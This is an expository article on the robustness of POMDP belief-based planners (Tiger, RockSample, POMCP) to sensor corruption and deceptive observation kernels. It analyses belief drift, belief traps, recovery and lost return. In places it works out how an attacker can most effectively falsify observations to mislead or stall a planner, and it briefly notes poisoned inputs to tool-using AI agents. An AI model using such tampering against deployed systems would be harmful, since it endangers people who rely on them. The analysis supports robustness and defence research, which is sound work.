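# Robustness of belief-based planners to corrupted or adversarially altered observations

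## How a belief-based planner uses observations, and where they can be altered

A belief-based planner is a program that chooses actions without seeing the true state of its world. It receives observations, which depend on the state but are sometimes wrong. It uses them to maintain a probability distribution over possible states, called its belief, and picks the action that looks best under that distribution. Such planners are used in robotics, autonomous navigation, healthcare and logistics.

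After it starts, a belief-based planner learns only from its observations, so a broken sensor, or someone tampering with one, can lead it into error even if the world and the program haven't changed. How large the error is depends on how the planner turns observations into beliefs and beliefs into actions.

### From observation to belief

The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, define it with seven items: a set S of states; a set A of actions; a transition model T(s′|s,a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′; a reward R; a set Ω of observations; an observation model O(o|s′,a), the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′; and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The planner uses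 its own copy of the observation model, which may not match the real sensor.

After each action a and observation o, the planner replaces its old belief b with a new one, b′, by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o|s′,a) · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s) / Pr(o|b,a)

where

Pr(o|b,a) = Σₛ′ O(o|s′,a) · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum over s gives the predicted probability of each state s′ before the observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(o|s′,a) then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely, relative to the others. Dividing by the normaliser, Pr(o|b,a), makes the results add up to 1. The normaliser is also the probability that the planner gave to this observation before it arrived, so a run of very small values may mean that something is wrong with the model or the sensor. If the normaliser is zero, the update is undefined.

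*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the belief update with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each non-goal square. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs for the four squares, from west to east, are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief that it is on the last square rises to 0.736. Not seeing the goal rules out the goal square because the model treats the goal sensor as infallible. If the sensor had failed on the first move, there would have been a one in three chance that the agent was on the goal while assigning that square probability zero.

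If the planner computes the belief properly, it contains everything in the past actions and observations that bears on the present state, so the planner can discard the history. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the belief gives the true probability of each state because the agent builds it from a correct model of the world. If the observation model is incorrect, the calculation still produces probabilities, but they are wrong.

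### The Tiger problem

The Tiger problem, which also comes from Kaelbling and colleagues, is simple enough to calculate by hand over several steps, unlike the corridor. An agent stands in front of two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening has a reward of −1, and the agent hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. Opening the safe door has a reward of 10. In Zhang and Zhu's version, opening the tiger's door has a reward of −20, and the game ends as soon as the agent opens either door.

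Other versions, including the 1998 original, give a penalty of 100 for opening the tiger's door. In these versions, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. Returns from the two kinds of version are not comparable.

Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, listens, and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the new belief is

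0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85

A second growl on the left gives

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

If the second growl had come from the right, the belief would have gone back to 0.5. Opposite growls cancel exactly, so only the difference between the numbers of left and right growls matters.

### From belief to action

One way to act on a belief is to compute the expected return of every plan in advance. A plan for the remaining steps specifies what to do first and what to do after each possible observation. It has one expected return for each possible true state, and the list of these numbers is called an alpha-vector. The plan's value is the average of these numbers weighted by the belief, so it is a linear function of the belief. The planner follows the plan with the highest value at its current belief. With a single step left,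 Tiger has three alpha-vectors. Listening is worth −1 wherever the tiger is. Opening the right door is worth 10 if the tiger is on the left and −20 if it is on the right. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has value 30b − 20, which is better than listening when b is above 0.63. (With the penalty of 100, the threshold is 0.90.) Opening the left door has the same values with left and right swapped. Longer horizons need more vectors. Three one-step plans combine into 27 two-step candidates, though Kaelbling and colleagues needed only five of these in their version. A false observation does harm when it pushes the belief across a threshold where the best plan changes.

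Exact methods of this sort become impractical on large problems. Silver and Veness (2010) introduced POMCP in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. It plans online by simulation and stores the belief as a collection of sample states, called particles. It builds a search tree whose nodes are histories of actions and observations. Each simulation draws a state from the collection and runs forward through a black-box simulator. Inside the tree, it picks the action with the highest sum of average return so far and a bonus for rarely tried actions. Beyond the tree, it follows a simple default policy, such as random moves, and then adds one new node. When time runs out, the planner takes the action with the highest average return and waits for a real observation. It then keeps only the particles whose simulated observation matches the real one. In Tiger, out of 1,000 simulated listens from an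 even belief, roughly 425 with the tiger on the left and 75 with it on the right would produce a growl on the left. Keeping only those particles gives the 85 to 15 split of Bayes' rule without applying the rule explicitly.

The method scales well enough that Silver and Veness could run it on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. They also proved that the search converges to the optimal values for a finite horizon if the belief is correct. An altered observation affects the belief at the filtering step, where a false reading makes the planner discard correct particles and keep wrong ones. After a long history, few particles may match the observations, and the planner has to make new ones by adding noise to those it has.

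A finite-state controller does not use the belief at run time. It is a finite graph in which each node specifies an action and each observation selects an edge to the next node. Kaelbling and colleagues extracted one from the solved Tiger problem. It keeps listening until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer growls. The same rule is best with the smaller penalty. Without discounting, opening after a lead of one growl is worth 5.5, while waiting for a lead of two is worth about 7.4. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening to 0.65, the controller needed a lead of five and a bigger graph.

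Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) note in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* that designers of such controllers normally draw edges only for observations that can occur under the planning model. If the controller receives an observation that the model rules out, it has no edge to follow. This is equivalent to a zero normaliser in a belief update.

### RockSample

Tiger has two states and one sensor, so conclusions from it could be artefacts of its size. RockSample, which Smith and Simmons introduced in 2004 in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, is the larger problem usually used alongside it. A rover moves over an n × n grid with k rocks. It knows its own position and the positions of the rocks, but not which rocks are good. It can check a rock with a long-range sensor, which returns "good" or "bad". Sampling a good rock earns a reward of 10 and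 turns the rock bad, while sampling a bad one incurs a penalty of 10. Leaving by the right-hand edge also earns 10. Moves and checks carry no reward or penalty. A 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks has 12,545 states.

Accuracy falls with distance. In Zhang and Zhu's version, a check from distance d is right with probability ½(1 + 2^(−d/20)), so it is always right at the rock, right 75% of the time at distance 20, and right close to 50% of the time from far away. The rover can get better information by driving closer, an option the Tiger agent lacks. Researchers still use the problem as a stand-in for planetary exploration. *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (2026) extends it to sensors with continuous readings and 15 by 15 maps.

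### Between the sensor and the planner

Zhang and Zhu model tampering as a deceptive kernel, a rule that replaces the observation the planner would have received with another. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on learned agents, describes the order of events. The sensor reads the true state, the attacker changes the reading, the agent acts on the changed reading, and the environment moves to its next state from the true state, which the attacker has not changed.

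Schott and colleagues conclude that a changed observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. This holds for the agents in their formal treatment, which act on the latest observation alone, but not for a planner with a belief. A false growl that doesn't change the planner's current decision stays in the belief and can change a decision several steps later.

If K(o′|o) is the probability that the kernel turns reading o into o′, sensor and kernel together behave like a single new sensor:

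O_K(o′|s) = Σₒ K(o′|o) O(o|s)

If a kernel flips each growl in Tiger with probability q, the planner receives a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85(1 − q) + 0.15q, or 0.85 − 0.7q. Flipping about 36% of the growls lowers this accuracy to 0.6, flipping half lowers it to 0.5, and flipping all of them lowers it to 0.15.

Zhang and Zhu define three kernels, which they label Prob, Rand and Oppo. The weakening kernel (Prob) multiplies the sensor's chance of being right by a constant below 1. The random kernel (Rand) ignores the reading and draws an observation uniformly. The opposite kernel (Oppo) always delivers a false observation. In their Tiger experiments, where returns fell with each loss of accuracy, the kernels left the planner with these chances of hearing the correct side:

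| What happens to the growl | Chance of hearing the correct side | Needs the true state? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | no |
| Weakening kernel | 0.60 | no |
| Random kernel | 0.50 | no |
| Every reading inverted (not one of the three) | 0.15 | no |
| Opposite kernel | 0 | yes |

The last two rows are different attacks. Inverting every reading corrects the 15% that were already wrong. To make every reading wrong, a kernel must output "right" whenever the tiger is on the left and "left" whenever it is on the right, which is impossible using the reading alone. The published opposite kernel therefore does not fit the paper's general definition of a kernel as a map from observation to observation. Whoever runs it must know where the tiger is, and the formula needs K(o′|o,s) in place of K(o′|o).

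An attacker could plausibly know the true state. Zhang and Zhu remark that only the random kernel resembles blinding a sensor, and that the others more likely act on the surroundings, by adding noise or transforming the signal from the thing observed. Someone who muffles the tiger and plays a recorded growl behind the safe door knows where the tiger is. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) also assumes that the adversary knows the true state, but requires the false observation to come from an allowed set close to that state. Still, an attacker who has broken into a microphone cable may not know where the tiger is, and a result about the opposite kernel applies only to an attacker who does.

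### Who alters the observations, and who knows

Much of the corruption in planners' observations is accidental. Kraske and colleagues name calibration drift and sensor degradation, and give the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose designers computed its policy with an approximate observation function. Schott and colleagues add the gap between a simulator and the real world. Deliberate alteration can produce exactly the same O_K as accidental corruption, and the two are then formally indistinguishable. But an attacker, unlike drift, chooses which readings to alter and has every reason to choose the one that matters most. In the security literature on AI agents, the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise models agents that call software tools as POMDPs and describes poisoned inputs that drive the agent's belief as far as possible from the true state.

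Whether the planner knows the kernel matters at least as much as which kernel the attacker uses. An unaware planner still uses O in its update, while an aware planner uses O_K. If both start at 0.5 and hear one growl on the left, the unaware planner moves to 0.85 in every row of the table. The aware planner's belief in "left" equals the accuracy in the row, which is 0.60 under weakening, 0.50 under the random kernel and 0.15 under inversion. Inversion does not harm the aware planner, because a belief of 0.15 in "left" is a belief of 0.85 in "right". The opposite kernel helps it, because one growl then identifies the correct side with certainty. The kernel that harms an aware planner is the random one, because it makes the growls uninformative.

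Awareness of the distortion would solve the problem if the planner knew the attacker's kernel and the kernel never changed, but attackers can conceal or change their kernels. A fixed distortion is set once and applies at every step. A history-dependent distortion can change with what has happened so far, for instance by leaving the first growl alone and reversing the second. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone that drifts because of a dented blade, which stays the same all day, or because of wind, which changes. The example concerns the drone's movement, but the paper treats uncertain observations in the same framework and proves that the two assumptions can lead to different optimal values.

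Distortions that change over time are not always malicious. Kraske and colleagues mention sensing software whose errors depend on context or on its own earlier estimates. A deliberate distortion can also be fixed, since an attacker may get only one chance to tamper with the microphone. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* argues that the history can also help the planner, because an agent that remembers past observations can detect and exploit patterns in them and so get more reward than any agent without memory.

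## How false observations move a belief and can hold it in uncertainty

In Tiger, a growl from one side cancels a growl from the other, and odds show this better than probabilities do. Let b be the planner's belief in the side where the tiger really is. The odds are b/(1 − b). After a growl from the correct side, Bayes' rule multiplies them by 0.85/0.15, which is 5.67, and after a growl from the wrong side it divides them by 5.67. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

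ln(b′/(1 − b′)) = ln(b/(1 − b)) ± 1.73

An even belief has log-odds of 0, a belief of 0.85 has log-odds of 1.73, and a belief of 0.97 has twice that.

The size of the step depends on the accuracy that the planner assumes, so for an unaware planner it stays at 1.73 whatever has happened to the sensor. A deceptive kernel changes only how often the step goes the right way. If the growls that reach the planner are right with probability q, the average change per listen, or drift, is

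q × 1.73 − (1 − q) × 1.73 = (2q − 1) × 1.73

The expected change in log-odds towards the correct door is +1.21 per listen for an honest sensor, +0.35 under the weakening kernel, 0 under the random kernel and −1.73 under the opposite kernel. Under the weakening kernel the planner still tends towards the truth, but needs 3.5 times as many listens as with an honest sensor to gain the same log-odds. Under the random kernel it falls into the belief trap, where its belief wanders without direction and it can listen for a long time before it is sure enough to act. Under the opposite kernel each listen makes it surer of the wrong door.

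### Where the belief ends up

For sensors with more than two readings, the drift depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), which measures how badly a distribution Q predicts data that come from P. The drift towards the truth is the divergence of the actual readings from the wrong hypothesis, minus their divergence from the right one. Under the weakening kernel, 60% of the growls come from the tiger's side. Their divergence is 0.53 from the wrong hypothesis and 0.18 from the right one, which gives the drift of 0.35 above.

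The lecture text *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) applies the same calculation to an agent that has ruled out the true source of its signals. The agent still becomes certain of whichever remaining hypothesis has the smaller divergence. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for much larger families of hypotheses. So a planner's certainty is no evidence that its observation model is correct. Under the weakening kernel, neither of the planner's hypotheses predicts a 60–40 split of growls, but the planner still becomes sure of one of them.

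Under the random kernel, the belief usually moves far from 0.5 even though the two divergences are equal. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) works through a case with the same structure, in which a statistician allows only for coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time and then tosses a fair one. Both hypotheses are equally bad, but there is a real chance that the data leave one of them with almost no probability. In Tiger, an unaware planner that listened 100 times under the random kernel would finish with an exactly even belief only 8% of the time. In the other 92%, it would assign one side a probability of at least 0.97, and that side would be wrong half the time.

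The drift changes in proportion to q, and each percentage point of lost accuracy reduces the log-odds gained per listen by 0.035. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*. For a given belief and action, a POMDP produces a probability distribution over next beliefs. The distributions for two models differ by no more than the sum of the total variation distances between their transition and observation probabilities. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The bound needs no assumptions about the models, and examples show that its linear form cannot be improved in general. They also use it to bound the losses of a controller that updates its beliefs with the wrong model, as an unaware planner does.

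A small distortion has little effect on a single update, but the effect can become large over many updates. For example, lowering q from 0.51 to 0.49 hardly changes any one step, yet it reverses the sign of the drift, so a planner that listened for long enough would become certain of the wrong side.

### How much one false reading matters

Zhang and Zhu measure the harm from one false reading by comparing two updates from the same starting point, one with the true observation and one with the false one. Write p for the planner's prior belief in the true state, p_T for the assumed accuracy of 0.85, and p_F for 0.15. The two new beliefs in the true state are

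b_true = p_T p / (p_T p + p_F(1 − p))

b_false = p_F p / (p_F p + p_T(1 − p))

and their ratio is

b_true / b_false = (p_T / p_F) × (p_F p + p_T(1 − p)) / (p_T p + p_F(1 − p))

As p rises from close to 0 to 1, the last fraction falls steadily from p_T/p_F to p_F/p_T. The ratio therefore lies between 1 and (p_T/p_F)², which is about 32.

That figure overstates the harm, because the ratio approaches 32 only when the planner already assigns the truth a probability near zero. From a prior of 0.01, a true growl raises the belief to 0.054 and a false one lowers it to 0.0018. These differ by a factor of 30, but the planner still strongly favors the wrong side in both cases. From an even prior, the beliefs are 0.85 after a true growl and 0.15 after a false one. Their ratio is only 5.67, but the difference in probability is larger than from any other prior.

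A true growl multiplies the odds of the correct state by 5.67 and a false one divides them by 5.67, so the resulting odds differ by a factor of 5.67², or about 32, whatever the prior. A false growl therefore sets the planner back by two growls, because it needs one true growl to cancel the false one and another to replace the one it missed.

Zhang and Zhu use the same bound for RockSample, but the accuracy of a check there falls with distance, and 0.85 is the accuracy from about ten squares away. On a 7 × 7 grid, even opposite corners are only 8.5 squares apart, which gives a factor of 47. The factor is 134 from five squares away and about 3,300 from the next square. At the rock there is no limit, because the planner treats the sensor as infallible there and a single false reading sets its belief in the truth to zero. If the kernel falsifies checks at every distance, as the opposite kernel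 does, each false reading does more damage as the rover gets closer to the rock.

### The belief trap as a random walk

Suppose a planner follows the Tiger controller's rule, but waits for a lead of k growls instead of two. The lead of correct growls over wrong ones is a random walk. It starts at 0, goes up by one with probability q and down by one otherwise, and stops at k or −k.

To find the probability of stopping at the correct end, take any sequence of growls that leads to k and reverse every growl in it. The result is a sequence of the same length that leads to −k. The original has k more correct growls than wrong ones, so it is (q/(1 − q))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every sequence, so it also gives the ratio of the total probabilities, and the planner opens the right door with probability

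1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k)

The mirror argument also shows that right and wrong decisions take equally long on average, so a long wait is not evidence of a mistake.

The lead changes by 2q − 1 per listen on average, so the average number of listens is the average final lead divided by 2q − 1. When q is 0.5, this formula gives 0/0, but the square of the lead then grows by 1 per listen on average. The planner stops listening when the square reaches k², so it listens k² times on average.

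| What happens to the growl | q | Right door, lead of 2 | Listens | Right door, lead of 5 | Listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 97% | 2.7 | 99.98% | 7.1 |
| Weakening kernel | 0.60 | 69% | 3.8 | 88% | 19.2 |
| Random kernel | 0.50 | 50% | 4 | 50% | 25 |
| Opposite kernel | 0 | 0% | 2 | 0% | 5 |

In every row, a planner with a lead of two opens the door with a belief of 0.97, but it is right 97% of the time only in the top row.

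A designer who suspects tampering might make the planner wait for more evidence, such as a lead of five observations for one door instead of two. Under the random kernel, this lengthens the wait from 4 listens to 25 without improving the choice. Under the opposite kernel, it only delays the mistake. Under the weakening kernel, it improves accuracy, but about 15 extra listens reduce the reward by 1 each, while the better chance of finding the safe door adds only about 6.

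Zhang and Zhu calculate how likely the trap is to hold a planner that stops listening once its belief exceeds 0.85, which requires a lead of two observations. The probability that the planner is still undecided is 2q(1 − q) after two listens and the square of that after four. These probabilities are 0.255 and 0.065 for the honest sensor, and 0.5 and 0.25 for the random kernel. They agree with the random walk and show that such a planner usually escapes the trap quickly. Under the random kernel, its chance of still being undecided after 50 listens is about 3 in 100 million.

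Zhang and Zhu's experiments fit this account less well. Their agents listened 1.33 times on average with the honest sensor, 1.42 times under the weakening kernel, 5.20 times under the random kernel and 1.28 times under the opposite kernel. Except under the random kernel, these averages are well below those in the table, so the agents must often have opened a door after a single growl. Under the random kernel, 33 of 1,000 runs ended in neither a right nor a wrong choice, and in extreme cases the agent was still undecided at the limit of 50 steps. No single value of k fits both the low averages and the undecided runs. Under the random kernel, a planner that needed a lead of four would reach the limit in about 2% of runs, but it would average 16 listens rather than 5.20.

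The likely explanation is that Zhang and Zhu trained their agents by trial and error, tested them after every tenth round of training, and pooled the tests. The results therefore mix well-trained agents with half-trained ones. They are good evidence that the random kernel prolongs listening, but 5.2 listens is a poor estimate of how long it would keep a competent planner listening. Agents deceived by the opposite kernel decided after about as many listens as agents that received unaltered observations.

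In RockSample, Zhang and Zhu counted how often a check changed the rover's classification of a rock. This happened in 26% of checks with uncorrupted sensors, 42% under the random kernel, and 23% under the opposite kernel. This is as expected from the drift, because random readings keep reversing the classification and consistent false ones settle it. The rover also made more checks under the random kernel, 5.7 per run instead of 4.4.

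"Belief trap" has a different meaning in recent work on language models. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that solve puzzles by asking questions. Its "belief trap region" is a set of beliefs that the agent never leaves once it enters, and where its expected progress towards the true answer is zero or negative. The observations are unaltered. The errors come from the agent's own updating and grow as the belief gets further from the truth. The Tiger trap, by contrast, is temporary, because a random walk between two finite limits reaches one of them with probability 1. The symptoms are still similar, since Zou and colleagues use redundant questions as a sign that an agent is stuck. Repeated, fruitless information-gathering therefore does not by itself show that anyone has altered the observations.

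### Recovery after the attack stops

Suppose an attacker forces five false growls on a planner that started with an even belief, then stops. The planner's belief in the true side is now 0.00017, which is only five steps below zero in log-odds. Unaltered growls recover 0.7 of a step per listen on average, so the belief returns to even after about seven listens (5/0.7 = 7.1). Another three listens bring the belief in the true side to 0.97.

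When the attack never stops, one false growl still undoes the average progress from 1/0.7, or 1.43, honest listens. An attacker who knows where the tiger is can therefore keep the drift at zero by forcing a false growl on 41% of listens, chosen at random.

The planner can recover only if it is still gathering observations when the attack ends. In Tiger, a planner that acts once the growls favor one side by two will open the wrong door after two false growls, which ends the game. The calculation matters more for planners that monitor for a long time before acting, or whose mistakes are reversible.

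In this example, the honest growls outweigh the false ones but do not remove their effect on the log-odds. If two planners hear the same growls from now on but one was deceived earlier, each new growl adds the same amount to both log-odds, so the gap between them never changes. Their probabilities converge only because both approach 1.

A change in the world can make past observations irrelevant. In the versions of Tiger where the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, the belief then returns to 0.5, regardless of earlier growls. Slower change also helps. If the tiger switched doors with probability 0.1 before each growl, the planner's predicted belief in either side could never fall below 0.1. Two successive growls from the tiger's current side would then raise the belief in that side above one half, however long the attack had lasted.

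*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) uses a strict form of forgetting, in which any two beliefs get closer after every action and observation. It says this can come from states that mix, as when the tiger moves, or from observations noisy enough to make the planner forget its prior belief. Tiger fails this condition while the tiger stays put, because a growl from the true side moves beliefs of 0.03 and 0.005 further apart, to about 0.15 and 0.03. Noise alone would not bring them closer, since a planner that knows the growls are random leaves its belief unchanged.

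### How fast informative observations correct a wrong belief

*The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007) defines the "value of observation", a number γ between 0 and 1 that measures how informative a sensor is. The distributions of readings that two beliefs predict must be at least γ times as far apart as the beliefs themselves. A sensor that reveals the state with probability 1 − ε and otherwise gives a random reading has γ = 1 − ε. Uncorrupted growls in Tiger come from such a sensor with ε = 0.3, so γ = 2q − 1 = 0.7. The weakening kernel lowers γ to 0.2, and the random kernel lowers it to 0.

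The measure γ ignores the direction of the error. Inverting every growl leaves γ at 0.7. The opposite kernel raises it to 1, even though a planner unaware of the corruption only goes wrong faster.

Even-Dar and colleagues study a planner that updates its belief using a slightly wrong model. They warn that errors may accumulate, and that if the planner gives a possible state a probability near zero, the mistake may be irreversible. They prove that if the update keeps every probability above a small minimum, the expected KL divergence between the correct belief and the planner's belief stays bounded. The bound grows with the model's errors and shrinks as γ rises.

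The bound is of little use against strong distortions. In Tiger, where the assumed sensor accuracy is 0.85, the bound rules something out only if the real accuracy is at least about 0.80. Below that, the bound exceeds the largest divergence that the minimum probability already allows. All three of Zhang and Zhu's kernels are far outside the range where the bound is informative.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) proves that beliefs correct faster under stricter conditions: the planner's model must be correct, the observations must be uncorrupted, and γ must be above zero. If two planners receive the same observations, one with the correct belief and the other starting from a uniform belief over S states, the average distance between their beliefs falls below a chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to ln(S/ε)/γ⁴. A second proof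 gives a bound that grows more slowly as γ shrinks but faster as ε shrinks. Both bounds apply to the average over many runs, and an individual observation can still push the two beliefs further apart.

After an attack, though, the planner's belief is confidently wrong, which is worse than uniform. One step of the proof covers this case too, as long as the planner has not ruled out any possible state. Roughly, the KL divergence from the correct belief falls by a constant amount per step while it is above 1, and by a constant factor once it is below 1. Tiger behaves the same way. If the correct belief is certainty, the divergence is −ln b, where b is the planner's belief in the true state. When b starts at one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 and falls by about 1.21 per honest listen, so b returns to 50% after about 11 listens.

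The constants in the proof are far too conservative to predict recovery times. Near the truth, the proof guarantees only that the average square root of the divergence shrinks by 0.003% per step when γ is 0.7. In Tiger, it shrinks by about 29% per step.

RockSample does not meet the conditions. Golowich and colleagues note that γ can be above zero only if there are at least as many possible observations as states, and RockSample has thousands of states but only two possible results for a check. In practice, a false belief about one rock stays until the rover checks that rock again, and uncorrupted readings from the other rocks do not correct it.

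The choice of distance also matters. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replace the sum of absolute differences with Euclidean distance. This makes the sensor's quality easy to compute, whereas finding the best γ for the original measure is NP-hard. They then construct a problem in which the sensor scores well on the new measure but forgetting takes at least on the order of S ln(1/ε) steps. With a thousand states, a wrong starting belief could last for thousands of observations.

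Dobson and colleagues also show that planning can be efficient without forgetting. It is enough that some decoder can guess each true state correctly with at least a fixed probability from the latest observation. The current belief may still depend on the whole history, so a sensor that is good enough for efficient planning may not quickly remove the effects of old false observations.

### When the belief is a set of particles

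All these recovery times assume that the planner stores its belief exactly. A planner like POMCP, which represents its belief with a limited number of particles, can lose every particle for the true state. In Tiger, five false growls reduce the exact odds of the true side to one in 5,800. If the planner holds 1,000 particles, the expected number on that side falls to 0.17, and more than 80% of the time none are left. Because the tiger doesn't move, the simulator cannot produce new ones, and the belief cannot recover however many accurate growls follow.

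A single unexpected observation can do similar damage. Silver and Veness's filter keeps only particles whose simulated observation matches the real one. If the planner gave the real observation probability p, the filter needs about 1/p simulations for each particle it keeps, and if the simulator never produces that observation, no particles remain. The search tree has the same weakness. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) points out that if the planner has rarely simulated the observation that arrives, the next node may have a poor belief estimate or may not exist.

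Camera images are an extreme case. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) describes the space of possible images as effectively unbounded. A simulated image will therefore almost never match the real one exactly, even if neither weather nor an attacker has corrupted the real image.

Other filters keep every particle and weight it by how well it explains the observation. They suffer from what *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) calls particle depletion, where a few particles have most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. It equals the number of particles if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single particle has all the weight. *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision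 Processes* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the problem is worst when an observation is very informative and the transition model rarely proposes the plausible states. Planners usually respond by resampling, drawing a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, but doing this too often fills the set with copies of a few states.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, in fairly general conditions, about e^D samples from one distribution are necessary and sufficient to represent another, where D is the KL divergence of the sampling distribution from the target. In a belief update, the samples come from the predicted belief and the target is the belief after the observation, so the number of particles the planner needs grows exponentially with how much the observation changes the belief.

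Suppose a rover in RockSample assigns a 99.9% probability to a rock being good. It drives up to the rock, checks it, and receives a false "bad". The planner's model treats the sensor as infallible at that distance, so only about one of 1,000 particles survives. D is ln 1,000, and 1,000 particles are barely enough. The surviving particle also contains a single guess about each of the other seven rocks. The belief now assigns probability 1 to each of those guesses, which erases what the rover had learned about those rocks from earlier readings.

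More particles would prevent this collapse but would not correct a false belief. Silver and Veness note that the particle belief approaches the exact belief as the number of particles grows. If the observations are false, the exact belief is also wrong. When Zhang and Zhu repeated their RockSample runs with more particles and simulations, the returns hardly changed.

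## What altered observations cost in expected return

A false belief harms a planner only when the planner acts on it, so the measure of an attack is the return the planner loses. Zhang and Zhu measured this loss on Tiger and RockSample in 2020. Their study is early and fairly small, and its Tiger results are much more reliable than its RockSample results.

### Tiger with a learned policy

The Tiger agent in these experiments learns its alpha-vectors with a single-layer neural network over 4,500 rounds of training, rather than computing them exactly. For each kernel, Zhang and Zhu pooled 1,000 test games from two training runs. With one test every ten rounds, two runs would give only 900 games, so one of these figures must be slightly off. They discounted rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step.

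| What happens to the growl | Discounted return | Right door | Wrong door | No door | Average listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.42 | 895 | 105 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Weakening kernel | −2.91 | 623 | 376 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Random kernel | −7.61 | 488 | 479 | 33 | 5.20 |
| Opposite kernel | −19.50 | 0 | 999 | 1 | 1.28 |

The margins of error on the returns are between 0.10 and 0.42, too small to change the ranking. Opening a door at random without listening earns −5 on average, which is more than the agents earned under the random kernel.

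The discounted return does not measure whether the opposite kernel also wastes the agent's time. At this discount rate, listening forever gives a return of −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20, the same as opening the tiger's door. An agent that always picks the wrong door therefore scores −20 however long it listens first.

Zhang and Zhu trained new alpha-vectors under each kernel, so the rows of the table differ in the agent's training as well as in the kernel. The agent in the third row learned the game from random growls, so it is not simply the baseline agent with a broken sensor. Its 5.20 listens could come from the effect of false readings on a given policy, their effect on training, or both.

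A fixed policy separates the effect of altered observations from the effect of training on them. Suppose the agent opens a door after one growl in four fifths of the games, and in the rest waits until one side leads by two growls. With unaltered observations, it listens 1.3 times on average and finds the safe door 87% of the time, close to the baseline row. Under the weakening kernel, it finds the safe door 62% of the time, as Zhang and Zhu also measured. But under the random kernel, it listens only 1.6 times on average. Most of the extra listening must therefore come from what the agents learned while training on random growls, so an attacker who randomized the growls for an already trained agent should not expect it.

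The returns are less sensitive to this problem. The next table compares them with the returns of two fixed policies, one that opens a door after a single growl and one that waits until one side leads by two growls.

| What happens to the growl | Zhang and Zhu, discounted | One growl, discounted | Lead of two, discounted | Lead of two, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.42 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
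| Weakening kernel | −2.91 | −2.9 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| Random kernel | −7.61 | −5.8 | −7.7 | −9.0 |
| Opposite kernel | −19.50 | −20.0 | −20.0 | −22.0 |

The undiscounted figures follow from the random walk in the previous section. Under the random kernel, for example, opening the chosen door returns (10 − 20)/2 = −5 on average and the four listens subtract 4, for a total of −9. (The 7.4 given earlier for a lead of two with an honest sensor leaves out the penalty for the first listen.) The fixed policies lose about as much as the trained agents, so the size of the losses does not depend on how Zhang and Zhu trained the agents. If anything, the measured losses are slightly too small, because the baseline agents opened doors too early and their returns were already lower.

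### RockSample with POMCP

Zhang and Zhu ran POMCP 500 times under each kernel on a RockSample map with eight rocks, randomizing the rocks' initial states. The weakening kernel multiplies the sensor's accuracy by 0.8, which is milder than in Tiger.

| What happens to the check | Discounted return | Undiscounted return | Rocks sampled | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.26 | 23.42 | 1.34 | 14.2 |
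| Weakening kernel | 13.78 | 21.34 | 1.15 | 13.9 |
| Random kernel | 8.93 | 15.68 | 0.57 | 14.7 |
| Opposite kernel | 5.68 | 10.04 | 0.00 | 12.9 |

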